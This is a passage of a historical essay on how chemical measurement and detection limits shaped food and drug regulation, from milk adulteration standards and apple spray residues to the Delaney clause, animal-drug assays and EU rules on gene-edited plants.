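The Supreme Court made this disagreement decisive. In *United States v. Lexington Mill* (1914), the government had seized 625 sacks of flour that a Nebraska company had bleached with a gas, which left traces of nitrites. The trial judge told the jury that adding any amount of poison broke the law. The Supreme Court held that the government had to show that this flour, with this amount of nitrite, might injure somebody. That could include someone old, weak or sick, and the government did not have to prove that anyone had fallen ill.

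In the Coca-Cola case (1916), everyone agreed that the syrup contained caffeine. The trial judge had stopped the case because he thought caffeine, as part of the recipe, was not "added". The Supreme Court held that an ingredient in a recipe could be an added one, and that a jury should decide whether it was harmful. The company settled before a jury could decide and cut the caffeine by about half. Hayes and Ruff thought such questions unsuitable for the "man on the street", but under the law, jurors decided them when experts disagreed.

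### Arsenic and lead on apples

Spray residues on apples raised both problems, because chemists had trouble measuring one of the poisons and officials could not agree on how much of it was safe. Growers began spraying orchards with lead arsenate in the 1890s to kill the codling moth, whose larvae tunnel into the fruit. It was cheap and stuck to the apples. The moths developed resistance, which led growers to spray more (Schooley, Weaver and colleagues, 2008, *The History of Lead Arsenate Use in Apple Production*).

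Scientists knew by 1907 that lead builds up in the body. But *Arsenical Residues after Spraying* (1917), which reported feeding experiments on guinea pigs, reassured readers that a healthy adult could not eat enough sprayed apples at one time to die. That may well have been true, but it didn't cover the effects of eating a sprayed apple every day for ten years.

The first limit was for arsenic and followed a British one. In 1903 a British commission had recommended less than 0.01 grain of arsenic trioxide per pound of food, or about 1.4 parts per million. *Spray Residue Work in Missouri* (Vinson, 1937) explains that Britain barred fruit above that level in 1925, which led the American government to set its own limit. Officials hoped that growers could meet the British figure in 1926 by wiping their apples. When that often failed, they raised the limit to 0.025 grain per pound, then lowered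 it in steps until it returned to 0.010 in 1932. They could lower it because growers had bought washing machines, not because human health had changed.

There was no limit for lead until 1933. A common explanation, that lead took too long to measure and inspectors used arsenic as a proxy, is only partly convincing. Arsenic is itself a poison, and the British had limited it for reasons unrelated to lead in apples. Vinson's history of the limits does not mention slow lead tests. Congressmen from the north-western states also lobbied the department against its residue rules on growers' behalf.

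Whatever officials intended, the arsenic limit did restrict lead, because the two arrived on the apple together. In lead arsenate, the weight of lead divided by the weight of arsenic trioxide is

207 ÷ 99 ≈ 2.1

An apple at the arsenic limit of 0.010 grain per pound should therefore have carried about 0.021 grain of lead. The first lead limit was 0.020 grain per pound, so it would have been only slightly stricter than the arsenic limit if the ratio of lead to arsenic had stayed the same.

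The ratio of lead to arsenic varied. In Vinson's samples from 1935, unwashed Red June apples had 1.2 times as much lead as arsenic trioxide, and unwashed Grimes apples had five times as much. Washing could raise the ratio further, because the acid that growers used sometimes removed nearly all the arsenic and left lead behind. An inspector who measured only arsenic would have passed one batch of washed Jonathan apples that had a legal 0.009 grain of arsenic trioxide but 0.027 grain of lead, 50 percent over the limit of 0.018 then in force.

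In the 1930s chemists began to measure small amounts of lead with dithizone, a reagent that changes colour when it binds to the metal. Vinson warned that zinc interfered with the test. But measuring lead separately showed that washing fruit to remove arsenic did not remove enough lead. To meet the lead limit, many Missouri growers had to use stronger acid, heat it to 110°F and leave the fruit in it longer.

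Measuring lead did not settle how much was safe. In 1937 Congress, urged by Clarence Cannon of Missouri, barred the FDA from spending money to study whether spray residues harmed people. The Public Health Service took over the question and studied people in an apple-growing district of Washington State. In 1940 the government relaxed the limits to 0.025 grain for arsenic and 0.050 grain for lead, even though laboratories could now measure lead better than ever. The new lead limit was nearly three times the old one.

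### The date and the contents

The 1938 Act came about in much the same way as the 1906 one. The FDA had been asking for a stronger law since 1933, but the patent medicine makers had held it up. In 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide after checking its flavour and appearance but not its toxicity. The solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. An ordinary animal test could have revealed the danger, but no law required one. The FDA could seize the bottles only because "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, which it did not. Congress passed the new Act within a year.

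The American evidence mostly suggests that scandals and elections, rather than the availability of tests, decided when Congress passed food laws. Assays for common frauds had existed for years by 1906, and any competent laboratory could have run the safety test that was not done in 1937. Chemistry did help create the demand for laws by making new frauds possible, and it gave campaigners their evidence.

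The contents of the laws depended more on what experts could define and measure. For drugs, the 1906 Act adopted the standards in the *United States Pharmacopoeia*, a reference book that already specified each drug's strength and purity. No such book existed for food, and Congress refused to authorise one. In 1909 Senator Weldon Heyburn, who had introduced the bill, said that the idea of setting standards by legislation had delayed the bill for almost a quarter of a century. Leaving food standards out helped the Act pass, but Hayes and Ruff show that officials then had to argue in court, case by case, about matters such as how much water belonged in oysters.

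Scandal also shaped what the laws contained. None of the bills before the Massengill deaths would have made companies prove a new drug safe before selling it, but the 1938 Act did. The Act also let officials set binding standards for food and limits for poisons that growers could not avoid using. Twenty years later, the Delaney clause banned food additives that cause cancer. These provisions dealt with weaknesses that officials had struggled with since 1906, and Congress could have enacted most of them that year.

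## Whether a numerical limit can stand in for proof

An analyst who found chicory in coffee knew it did not belong there. Milk was harder to judge, because it is about seven-eighths water and added water looks the same as the cow's own. British analysts could measure how little fat and other solids a sample contained, but they could not tell from the measurement whether a dealer had tampered with the milk or the cow had produced it that way. In 1901 the government set presumptive limits for fat and for the other solids. The limits helped end a long argument between chemists, but dealers could also use them to work out how far to dilute rich milk without much risk.

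### Average milk and the poorest milk

Gross fraud was easy to recognise. Atkins cites an 1872 investigation by the *British Medical Journal*, which found that the milk supplied to eight London hospitals had lost 63% of its fat on average and contained 23% added water.

Smaller additions were hard to prove because milk varies naturally. Channel Island cows give richer milk than Friesians. Milk is also thinner in the morning, at the start of a cow's lactation, and when she eats brewers' grains. It varies even from the beginning to the end of one milking. Atkins, in *Laboratories, laws and the career of a commodity*, quotes a 1928 remark that a dairyman could divide the yield of each quarter of the udder into 20 portions, all of different quality, and was entitled to sell every one.

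The cheapest instrument, the lactometer, floated in the milk and showed its density. Adding water makes milk less dense, but removing cream makes it denser, because fat is lighter than water. A dealer who did both in the right proportions could restore the normal reading. So from the 1870s chemists measured the fat and the other solids separately. The other solids were the better guide to watering, since skimming hardly changes them.

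To turn a reading into an accusation, the analyst had to assume what the milk had been like before anybody touched it:

added water = 1 − (solids found ÷ solids in genuine milk)

Suppose genuine milk averages 9% non-fat solids but sometimes falls to 8.5%, and a sample contains 8.1%. An analyst would estimate that the sample is 10% added water if he compared it with the average, but only about 5% if he compared it with the poorest genuine milk. The sample may contain no added water at all if it came from a cow whose milk is unusually low in solids.

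The outcome of an 1897 prosecution in Westminster depended on this choice. James Edmunds, the Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster, analysed a sample of milk. The seller's chemist and the Government Laboratory, which acted as referee, also analysed it.

| | Total solids | Fat | Other solids | Compared with | Added water certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edmunds | 10.94% | 2.69% | 8.25% | Average milk, 12.5% total solids | 12% |
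| Seller's chemist | 10.86% | 3.14% | 7.72% | Poorest passable milk, 8.5% other solids | At least 9% |
| Government Laboratory | 10.87% | 2.67% | 8.20% | Poorest passable milk, 8.5% other solids | At least 3% |

The three chemists agreed almost exactly on the total solids. Edmunds and the referee also agreed on the fat, so nearly all the difference between 12% and 3% came from the milk they each assumed for comparison. The seller's own chemist produced a worse figure for his client than the referee did because he used a different method for fat and found more of it, which left less of the total to count as other solids.

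The referee's certificate omitted its standard of comparison, which Edmunds obtained only after a long correspondence. He also asked whether the laboratory had adjusted its figures for decay, since it had analysed the milk six weeks after he had. The laboratory first certified that it had made an addition for decay, then wrote that it had made "practically no addition", and finally that it had made none. The magistrate fined the seller ten shillings, but Edmunds's vestry had to pay its own costs because of the certificate.

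Edmunds's practice also had the weakness of treating nearly identical samples very differently. According to his *Report for the year 1899 made to the Vestry of Saint James*, he condemned milk only if it had less than 11.25% total solids, but calculated the added water from an average of 12.5%. He called a sample with 11.3% merely "poor", but certified one with 11.2% as containing about 10% added water. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point could therefore make a farmer with poor cows appear guilty of substantial fraud rather than no offence.

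### The referee and the dairy company

The Government Laboratory had been the referee since the 1875 Act, when it was the Inland Revenue's laboratory at Somerset House. Its chemists wanted to allow for thin but genuine milk, so they accepted milk with 2.5% fat until 1894, then raised the minimum to 2.7%, and to 3% in 1899. The Society of Public Analysts had started with minimums of 2.5% fat and 9% other solids, and later changed them to 3% and 8.5%. Not all analysts used the Society's limits.

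Atkins reports that Somerset House, the referee, disagreed with the public analysts in a quarter of the cases referred to it between 1875 and 1894. Stanziani and Atkins, in *From Laboratory Expertise to Litigation*, report that the referee prevailed in as many as half of the milk cases. Both figures cover only disputed results, so the two sides would have agreed more often on ordinary samples.

The public analysts thought the government chemists were badly qualified. The editor of a trade paper, *Food and Sanitation*, wrote in 1894 that they were "scientifically" dead and that there was no excuse for leaving them unburied. F. J. Lloyd, a chemist who advised dairy farmers and dairymen, made a more serious charge in 1896 when he told a parliamentary committee that the referee's low standards had caused the enormous amount of adulteration then in the country.

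Lloyd had a point, because a dealer with average milk could water it down to the referee's standard. But a referee who judged all milk against the average would have convicted honest sellers whose cows gave poor milk. Chemists could find out how often genuine milk was poor by analysing enough of it, but better chemistry could not settle how many guilty sellers to let off in order to spare an innocent one.

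A private business, the Aylesbury Dairy Company, did most of this work. From 1881 it took 10,000 to 20,000 milk samples a year, and its chemist Henry Droop Richmond handled 330,000 over two decades. Earlier arguments had often relied on a few small herds. The company's series became the standard one, although it bought only from farms with good conditions and would have sampled little milk from badly fed cows. No one knows which breeds its suppliers kept.

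Other large collections of samples gave different results. In Dublin, Cameron's 100,000 samples over forty years averaged 13% to 15% total solids, well above what Edmunds called a good average in London. Local authorities' samples were biased in the opposite direction from the Aylesbury company's, because the authorities sought out milk from sellers they suspected. Atkins thinks ordinary shop milk lay between the two.

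### The presumption of 1901

The *Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1899* let the Board of Agriculture decide how little of a normal ingredient milk could contain before it was presumed not to be genuine. The Board's *Sale of Milk Regulations, 1901* set the limits at 3% fat and 8.5% other solids. If a sample fell below either, the court had to presume that someone had added water or removed part of the milk, "until the contrary is proved".

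The large dairies had for years required about 3% fat and 9% other solids from their suppliers, so the law adopted slightly looser versions of their figures. Atkins says the committee behind the regulations did not represent the views of witnesses outside those companies. The figures could still be right, and a municipal commission in Paris had reached the same ones in 1897. But the companies had collected much of the evidence, and they could meet the limits more easily than a farmer with a few poor cows.

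Milk below the limits could still be legal. The seller's main way to prove it was the "appeal to the cow", an analysis of milk taken from the herd under supervision. This could work when the seller kept the cows. In 1899, before the regulations, a magistrate in south-east London ordered an analysis of milk fresh from the cow and dismissed a charge of adding 10% water after that milk proved abnormal. A shopkeeper whose milk came by train from several farms could hardly do the same. Barham, a committee member who wrote a minority report, objected that the test would never be quick enough and that it would be exceptionally difficult to trace milk to a herd, let alone to one cow.

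He also thought that presuming guilt was contrary to the traditions of English law. The Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster, made the same complaint in 1900 and suggested a simpler rule, under which it would be illegal to sell milk with less than about 11.5% total solids, whatever the cause. This would have stopped some farmers from selling their cows' unaltered milk, but without accusing them of cheating. It would also have better reflected what an analyst could show.

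The case for the presumption is that the seller was better placed than the analyst to know where the milk had come from. This is convincing for a farmer but weaker for a shopkeeper. Some sellers' explanations were implausible. Atkins describes a milk seller in Wigton who was fined for adding 10.6% water. He said he had left the lid off the can overnight in the rain, but someone calculated that this would have taken twelve inches of rain.

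### What the official figures counted

The official milk figures begin in 1877, when analysts found a quarter of the milk they examined seriously adulterated, according to The Victorian Web. Atkins reports that the rate for England and Wales was just over 10% by 1907/8. London took nineteen years longer than the rest of the country to get below 12%.

Several things make the fall hard to interpret:

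- Analysts used different standards. In one year after 1901, 14 London districts reported 4.9% of their milk as containing less than 5% added water, while 15 other districts reported only 0.56%. Most analysts in the stricter districts kept to the regulations, while many of the others passed small shortages as genuine.
- Officers sent on only the samples that failed a lactometer test. This raised the rate, because the analyst never saw most of the good milk, but it also hid milk that somebody had both skimmed and watered.
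- Officers bought as strangers, whom shopkeepers cheated less than their regular customers.
- Authorities took more samples as time went on. If they had begun with the worst shops, the rate would have fallen even if nobody had become more honest.

In 1910 the Medical Officer of Health for the City of London took further samples from farmers whose milk the analyst had condemned, and every sample was genuine. He attributed this to the farmers' suspicion that their deliveries were being watched.

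Even so, some of the improvement was probably real. Milk that was a quarter added water would have failed every standard in use, and analysts found it much less often by 1900 than in the 1870s. The figures are much less reliable for small or skilful adulteration.

### Diluting milk to the limit

The skilful method, which dealers called "toning", was to mix rich milk with separated milk, from which a machine had removed nearly all the cream, until the fat was just above the limit. Measuring the other solids did not reveal the mixing, because separated milk contains at least as much of them as whole milk.

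In 1908 the Medical Officer of Health for Islington (1908) found that milk arriving from farms at Finsbury Park station contained 3.91% fat. The room this left a dealer is easy to calculate:

100 gallons × (3.91 ÷ 3.00) = 130 gallons

A dealer could therefore add about 30 gallons of separated milk to every 100 and still comply. The officer put the figure at only one-twelfth by weight, which does not fit his own measurements. He was sure that adding separated milk, known as toning, was common. A man well known in the trade, who saw no harm in it, had said at a recent trial that nearly all dealers did it.

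Islington's official rate of adulteration fell from 18.7% in 1892 to 8.6% in 1908. The officer accepted that detectable adulteration was lower than ever, but wrote, in a passage Atkins quotes, that "it is very doubtful if adulteration is actually less". His samples support this doubt. In one set of figures, milk at the station averaged 3.88% fat, while milk from the borough's sellers on weekdays averaged 3.52%. If separated milk caused the whole difference, sellers had added about 10 gallons of it to every 100 gallons of milk, yet their average sample was still well above the limit.

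The City of London's figures are more dramatic but less reliable. According to the Medical Officer of Health for the City of London (1912), the share of samples found adulterated fell from 21.2% in 1901 to 4.2% in 1910. The average fat in the milk samples he reported also fell, from 4% in 1902 to 3.17% in 1910, while the other solids averaged 8.79% in both years. Adding enough water to lower the fat that much would have cut the other solids to about 7%, so it is more likely that somebody removed cream or added separated milk.

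The season could explain part of the difference, because the officer took the 1902 samples in March and most of the 1910 samples in June. Another large dairy found its fat standard hardest to meet in May. The Medical Officer of Health for Lewisham recorded only a small fall in the average fat in genuine samples there, from 3.66% in 1902 to 3.55% in 1911. Still, the City's June samples look suspicious, because 12 of the 26 listed had between 3% and 3.2% fat and only two had between 2.8% and 3%. Cows would not produce such a sharp drop at the legal limit, though 26 samples are too few to rule out chance.

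According to Hansard, the minister told the Commons in August 1901, before the regulations took effect, that he was preparing circulars to protect sellers of genuine thin milk and to prevent rich milk from "being reduced to that limit". An MP suggested adding a harmless marker to separated milk so that analysts could detect it later. The minister replied that this would need new legislation.

The Islington officer wanted to judge each dealer's milk against the average of what that dealer had received the same day. He also wanted separated milk to travel in churns with a painted band, and dealers to record what they did with it. His proposals relied on sampling at the station and on records because no analysis of the final mixture could distinguish toned milk from milk that was naturally low in fat. Parliament later made toning an offence, but analysts still could not tell the two apart.

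### What the limit gave up

By 1914 the dispute between the public analysts and the government chemists had become much less heated. Stanziani and Atkins attribute this to broad agreement on methods of analysis. A common limit must also have helped, since the Westminster chemists had agreed on the solids and still certified different figures, 3% and 12%. The limit gave courts a rule they could apply without deciding what a typical cow's milk contained.

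In return, the law largely gave up distinguishing between milk as it came from the cow and milk that a dealer had reduced to 3% fat. Some magistrates gave up more. The 3% figure was meant as a warning about the poorest milk, but the Local Government Board complained in 1909 that these magistrates took it for average quality and passed anything within 5% or 10% of it, although good average milk contained nearly 3.5%.

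Atkins argues that the public came to trust fat because it was what chemists could measure best. Farmers and dairies then made their money by delivering just enough of it. Neither of the legal figures covered dirt or bacteria, which probably mattered more to the children who drank the milk. In the twentieth century farmers also switched to Friesians, which gave more milk but made it thinner. By 1960 the average for solids other than fat had fallen from 8.8% to 8.6%, barely above the limit, and a substantial minority of farmers were unknowingly sending out milk in April that the law presumed to be adulterated. Since 1993 European law has let dairies adjust whole milk to 3.5% fat, so a version of what the Islington officer wanted to prosecute is now routine manufacturing.

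Analysts eventually got a better test for added water. Genuine milk freezes within a narrow range of temperatures even when it is naturally poor, and added water moves the freezing point towards that of water. The Medical Officer of Health for Stepney explained that analysts could now clear naturally poor milk without relying on the 8.5% figure, and could also catch watered milk that met it. In one of his examples, a sample satisfied the regulations although its freezing point indicated 6.6% added water.

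Magistrates at the local police court began to convict on the freezing point alone. But the test worked only on fresh milk, so a referee could not repeat it on the reserve sample if the seller disputed the result. The test also could not detect added separated milk (toning), because separated milk freezes at practically the same temperature as whole milk.

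## Zero limits and rules that make the seller supply the test

A zero limit gets stricter as instruments improve, because chemists can detect smaller amounts, while a 3% limit on milk fat stays the same. In 1958 the US Congress set a zero limit for food additives that cause cancer. Officials and courts spent decades working out how to apply it, and one of their solutions was to make the seller of a substance supply the test for it. European law does the same for genetically modified food, but breeders can now make plants for which nobody can supply a test.

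### A zero that kept moving

The Delaney clause, named after Congressman James Delaney, is part of a 1958 law that required manufacturers to show that an additive was safe before they sold it. Under the clause, no additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Its supporters expected it to affect few substances, according to *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (1988) by Richard Merrill, a former chief lawyer of the FDA. A government cancer researcher who argued for a ban in 1957 listed only four direct additives, eight colours and three classes of contaminant as suspected carcinogens.

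It doesn't take a sensitive assay to know that a manufacturer has put saccharin in a drink. But the law also covered substances that reach food indirectly, for example from packaging or from drugs in animal feed. Only an assay could show whether these were present, so in practice "none" meant none that the assay could detect.

Until the mid-1950s, an analyst who found less than 0.05 parts per million of a pesticide usually reported zero. New kinds of chromatography, which separates a mixture so that a chemist can measure each part, then made assays more than a thousand times as sensitive. When FDA chemists surveyed 120 foods in the early 1980s, they found 60 chemicals, including 39 at levels below 0.05 parts per million that analysts in 1955 would probably have missed. Many of the 60 fell outside the clause, but assays for carcinogens improved in the same way, from parts per million to parts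 per billion and sometimes further. Each improvement tightened the limit without a vote in Congress.

Toxicologists were also finding more carcinogens, including natural ones in ordinary food. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated that diet contributed to nearly a third of cancers but that additives, including pesticide residues, accounted for no more than 1%. These findings made the clause seem to target the wrong risks. Its defenders could reply that nobody had established a safe dose for some carcinogens, and that a manufacturer can leave out a dye more easily than a farmer can remove a plant's natural poisons.

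The FDA rarely used the clause. Merrill counts four times that the agency refused to allow a substance on that basis. The agency also decided that the clause did not cover industrial pollutants in fish, because they served no purpose in food and so were not "additives". In 1977 it proposed to ban saccharin after a Canadian study found tumours in male rats. Diabetics' doctors and buyers of diet drinks protested, and Congress blocked the ban.

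### Diethylstilbestrol and the approved method

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic hormone that farmers used to make cattle grow faster. Scientists knew by 1958 that it caused cancer in animals. The FDA had approved it on the assumption that no measurable amount stayed in the meat. Existing approvals remained valid under the new law, but the FDA stopped granting new ones, so the existing sellers faced no new competitors.

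In 1962 Congress added an exception to the clause that let in their competitors. Farmers could give animals a carcinogenic drug if it did not harm the animals and if "no residue" would be found in the meat, milk or eggs by an FDA-approved method. The drug's legality then depended on what the approved assay could detect.

*The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, reviews the debate. Representative Leonor Sullivan had warned that new tests often revealed residues that earlier ones had missed. She reminded colleagues that the government had spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from sale after a residue turned up in their skin. The House rejected her amendment to delete the exception. Drug makers feared instead that officials would keep demanding more sensitive assays and cancel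 old approvals. The health secretary, Arthur Flemming, had told them in 1960 that this would not happen without good scientific reason, but that industry would have to develop and supply the assays.

Sullivan turned out to be right about DES. Until 1971, analysts could not detect it in beef liver if the farmer had stopped feeding DES to the cattle 48 hours before slaughter. That year new assays found it, and the FDA extended the waiting period to seven days. By mid-1972 analysts were finding still more. Researchers then implanted cattle with radioactively labeled DES and could detect traces 120 days later.

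The FDA withdrew its approvals of DES in 1972 and 1973, but a court overturned the orders in 1974 because the agency had not held a proper hearing. The FDA ended the use of DES in 1979, arguing in part that every available assay was inadequate. Without an acceptable assay, the exception no longer applied, so the FDA did not have to prove that a particular steak contained DES.

### From a risk to a detection limit

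The DES dispute forced the FDA to decide how good an assay had to be. At first it asked for the best practical method, but chemists kept inventing better ones. By 1970 it generally demanded an assay that could measure two parts per billion (ppb). This standard was simpler, but it treated weak and strong carcinogens alike.

In 1973 the FDA proposed starting from the risk instead, which it called the sensitivity-of-method approach. Officials choose a lifetime cancer risk small enough to disregard, use animal experiments to estimate the dose that would cause it, and calculate how much residue a food could contain without exceeding that dose. The drug's sponsor, the company that wants to sell it, must then supply an assay that can measure that amount.

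The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that

- a drug causes cancer in 10% of rats when it makes up 10,000 ppb of their diet,
- a person eats 1,500 grams of food a day, of which 100 grams is liver and the rest contains none of the drug, and
- the assay measures one breakdown product, the "marker", which makes up a third of the residue in liver.

The acceptable risk is one in a million, which is 100,000 times smaller than 10%. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, the safe level in the whole diet is

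10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 ppb

Only one-fifteenth of the diet is liver, so the liver can contain 15 times as much:

0.1 × (1,500 ÷ 100) = 1.5 ppb

A third of that is the marker:

1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 ppb

The company therefore needs an assay that can reliably measure 0.5 ppb of the marker in liver. The FDA's old standard of 2 ppb would have been four times too lax for this drug. For a drug one-hundredth as potent, an assay that could measure 50 ppb would be enough.

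The answer depends on what risk is acceptable and on the assumption that risk falls in proportion to dose, and a chemist can't decide either. The FDA first proposed an acceptable risk of one in 100 million and changed it to one in a million in 1977. At the original figure, the company in the example would need an assay 100 times as sensitive, able to measure 0.005 ppb. If the drug is harmless below some threshold, the company would have to supply a far more sensitive assay than is needed to protect public health.

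Under the final version of the rule, in 1987, the FDA treated meat as having "no residue" if the amount was below the one-in-a-million level, even if the approved assay had detected some. The Office of Legal Counsel rejected this in 1995 because any detected residue still counts as a residue. FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term “No Residue”* (2002) changed the rule. The assay must still be at least as sensitive as the risk calculation requires, but now it must also detect no residue.

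This gives companies a reason not to supply a better assay than they have to. If the company in the example offered one that could confirm 0.1 ppb, its drug would have to meet a limit five times stricter than the risk calculation requires, and farmers might have to wait longer before slaughter. The FDA expected any such burden to be very small. The Office of Legal Counsel had also concluded that the FDA need not adopt the most sensitive method available, so a new assay doesn't tighten the zero limit for animal drugs until officials approve it.

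### How much is too little to count

The exception for animal drugs did not cover other traces, so the FDA looked for a general way to ignore the smallest ones. The courts would let the agency decide that a substance was not an additive, but they would not let it decide that an additive's cancer risk was too small to matter.

*Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979) concerned a plastic drinks bottle. The FDA had banned it in 1977 because acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make the plastic, might seep into the drink. A test that could detect 10 parts per billion found none from the newest bottles. The FDA argued from the physics of diffusion that some must still be getting through. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back to the agency. It said the FDA needed reasonable confidence that a meaningful amount entered the drink, and could disregard an amount too small to raise any safety concern.

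This was a sensible limit on arguing from theory, because almost any container sheds a few molecules. It also let the FDA avoid the Delaney clause in such cases, since the clause applied only to substances that counted as additives.

The FDA then tried to extend the idea to substances that were clearly additives. In 1986 it approved the dye Orange No. 17 for cosmetics and external drugs. The dye caused cancer in laboratory animals, but the FDA estimated the risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion. The same appeals court overturned the approval in 1987. It accepted that "trivial" was a fair description of the risk but held that Congress had left no exception for trivial risks.

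*Les v. Reilly* (1992) applied similar reasoning to pesticides, with stranger results. Officials set a legal limit for each pesticide on a raw crop. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) explains that this limit could also cover food made from the crop, but only if processing did not raise the concentration. The environmental writer Donella Meadows gives the example of a pesticide that is legal at 7 parts per million in an apple but reaches 8 in the apple sauce. The sauce then needed separate permission, which the Delaney clause prohibited if the pesticide caused cancer.

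The Environmental Protection Agency had allowed four such pesticides in processed food because it thought the risk was negligible. A federal appeals court in California ruled that the agency could not do this. Shoppers could therefore buy an apple with a carcinogenic residue but not applesauce with slightly more of it, even if both risks were tiny. More sensitive tests made the problem worse because they detected small increases that earlier tests would have missed.

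Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in 1996, with a 417 to 0 vote in the House and no objection in the Senate. Residues in raw and processed foods must now meet the same standard, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The FDA had long used this phrase for additives, and according to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (Regulation, 1985), nobody had taken it to mean zero risk.

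The clause still covers additives, dyes and animal drugs. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke approval of the food dye Red No. 3. The dye causes tumours in male rats, but the FDA does not believe that the mechanism operates in people.

The zero limit's one real advantage was that officials did not have to defend a particular number of cancers as acceptable, and companies had little room to argue about doses. But the rule also became stricter for reasons unrelated to health.

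### When the seller's test is not good enough

Making the seller supply the assay seems fair because the company knows its product best, earns money from it and can build the cost of the assay into the price. The incentive to supply one is strong for a new product, because the company can't sell it without an acceptable assay. The incentive is much weaker once the product is on the market, as the case of the pig drug carbadox shows.

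Carbadox causes cancer in laboratory animals, and farmers may use it only under the 1962 exception. STAT (2023) reports an advocacy group's claim that it is the last feed additive approved under that exception. The official assay measures a marker in the pig's liver, but the FDA says this marker does not adequately track the residues that matter for cancer. Arsenic failed as a proxy for lead on sprayed apples in much the same way.

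Food Safety Magazine reports that the FDA told the manufacturer, Phibro, in 2005 that it needed more data on the assay. The FDA proposed revoking the assay in 2020 and did so in November 2023, when it also proposed withdrawing the drug (NGFA, *FDA proposes to revoke use of carbadox in medicated swine feed*, 2023). Phibro contested the decision and sued. Two years later, a letter from the Consumer Federation of America (2025) complained that carbadox was still on sale. The FDA held that nobody had an adequate method for checking whether the meat was safe, yet farmers could keep using the drug until the withdrawal procedure was finished.

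Phibro is entitled to a hearing, and the FDA may be wrong about the assay. But a company in this position loses little by delaying. A rule that makes the seller supply the test needs a date on which sales stop if the seller has not supplied it. Otherwise, the burden gradually passes back to the regulator.

### Genetically modified food

Since 2003, European companies that want to sell a genetically modified food have had to submit a method for detecting and identifying it. An official European laboratory tests the method before the authorities approve the food, so the company cannot simply choose one that favors its product.

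The duty to supply a test works well for transgenic plants, which contain genes from a species they could not have bred with. The inserted DNA sits at a particular place in the plant's own DNA. An analyst can identify a developer's plant by looking for the sequence that spans the join, which no other plant has. The developer knows where the join is, so it can design the test far more easily than an outsider could.

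Even this rule covers some foods that laboratory tests may not be able to identify. Highly refined oil from a genetically modified plant may contain no usable DNA, but European law still requires a label. Inspectors then have to rely on records that trace the crop from farm to factory. Legislators wanted the label to tell shoppers how the food was produced, whether or not a test could detect it.

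Gene-edited plants can be harder to identify, because a breeder can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding anything from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that organisms made with new techniques of this kind fell under the existing rules, so developers had to supply a method for identifying them. But the same change can arise by natural mutation or conventional breeding. In a 2023 report, the EU's network of official laboratories stressed that when plants had identical DNA sequences, analysts could not tell how each had been produced.

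An analyst who knows where to look may well detect the change, but cannot tell from the sequence alone whether somebody made it. Analysts looking for added water in milk could at least compare the whole mixture with genuine milk, whereas two plants with the same DNA have no genetic difference to find. Gene editing therefore shows a clear limit to the view that a rule will bring the test, because a legal duty can get research funded but cannot produce an assay for a difference that is not in the product.

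The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) splits these plants into two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Edits that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding | All other plants made with the covered techniques |
| Approval | Officials check that the plant qualifies | Full authorisation, with a risk assessment |
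| Detection method from the developer | Not required | Required, with looser standards if identification is not feasible |
| Label on seed | "NGT-1" and an identification number | Genetically modified |
| Label on food | None | Genetically modified |

Plants that breeders have edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the edit. If the developer of a category 2 plant says it cannot supply a method for identifying the plant, it has to justify this. The official laboratory assesses the justification and publishes its conclusion, which makes it harder for a company to claim that a method is impossible when it is only expensive.

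According to *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (Brunton, 2026), the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026. The European Commission says it will apply two years after that, so as of late 2026 the new labelling duties have not begun. The Commission still has to write the detailed rules, including what a developer must provide when it cannot identify its own plant.

The lack of a test influenced these labels. The preamble says that the old rules were hard to enforce for gene-edited plants and cites the laboratories' findings. The new label goes on seed, at the stage where the breeder knows how the plant was made and can pass that information on. A public database lists each approved plant. Organic farmers, who may not use category 1 plants, will have to avoid them by checking seed labels and records, because testing the harvest could not show for certain whether it contained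 them.

But the EU could have kept the food label despite the missing test by enforcing it through records, as it does for refined oil. The regulation justifies treating category 1 plants like conventional ones on the separate ground that their risks are comparable. A perfect test would not resolve the disagreement over labelling, because people who accept that argument would still have little need for a food label, and people who object to gene editing on principle would still need one.

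AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) quotes Luigi Tozzi of the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe, who says the law creates "invisible and undetectable" plants with no labelling or traceability. That is true of food on the shelf but overstated for seed. His worry is still reasonable, because if a breeder sold an edited variety without declaring it, an inspector would probably need the breeder's laboratory notes or information from an employee to prove it.

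### What better measurement cannot settle

A 2026 essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, uses the history of the Delaney clause to argue that better measurement will not resolve disputes about AI policy. "Forever chemicals," or PFAS, are synthetic compounds that persist in the environment. Toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont saw signs of harm in rats around 1961, but the company suppressed the evidence, and the chemicals had spread widely before public research caught up. The essay suggests that some harms from AI may also build up slowly while the evidence stays hidden in company files.

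Its main evidence comes from the 1970s, when American agencies produced very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they used different statistical assumptions. In a 1983 report known as the Red Book, the National Research Council told them to separate two jobs. Scientists should assess how large a risk is and how sure they are of it, and policymakers should decide what to do about it. Mixing the two lets officials adjust the science to suit a policy, or present a policy as though it followed from the science alone.

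The essay accepts that the separation did not end the arguments. Scientists still had to choose how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, and the choice could change the answer by orders of magnitude. Its example is a 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk. According to the essay, the order cited no new evidence. Changing the assumption would allow higher exposures without anyone having to argue openly that more cancers were acceptable.

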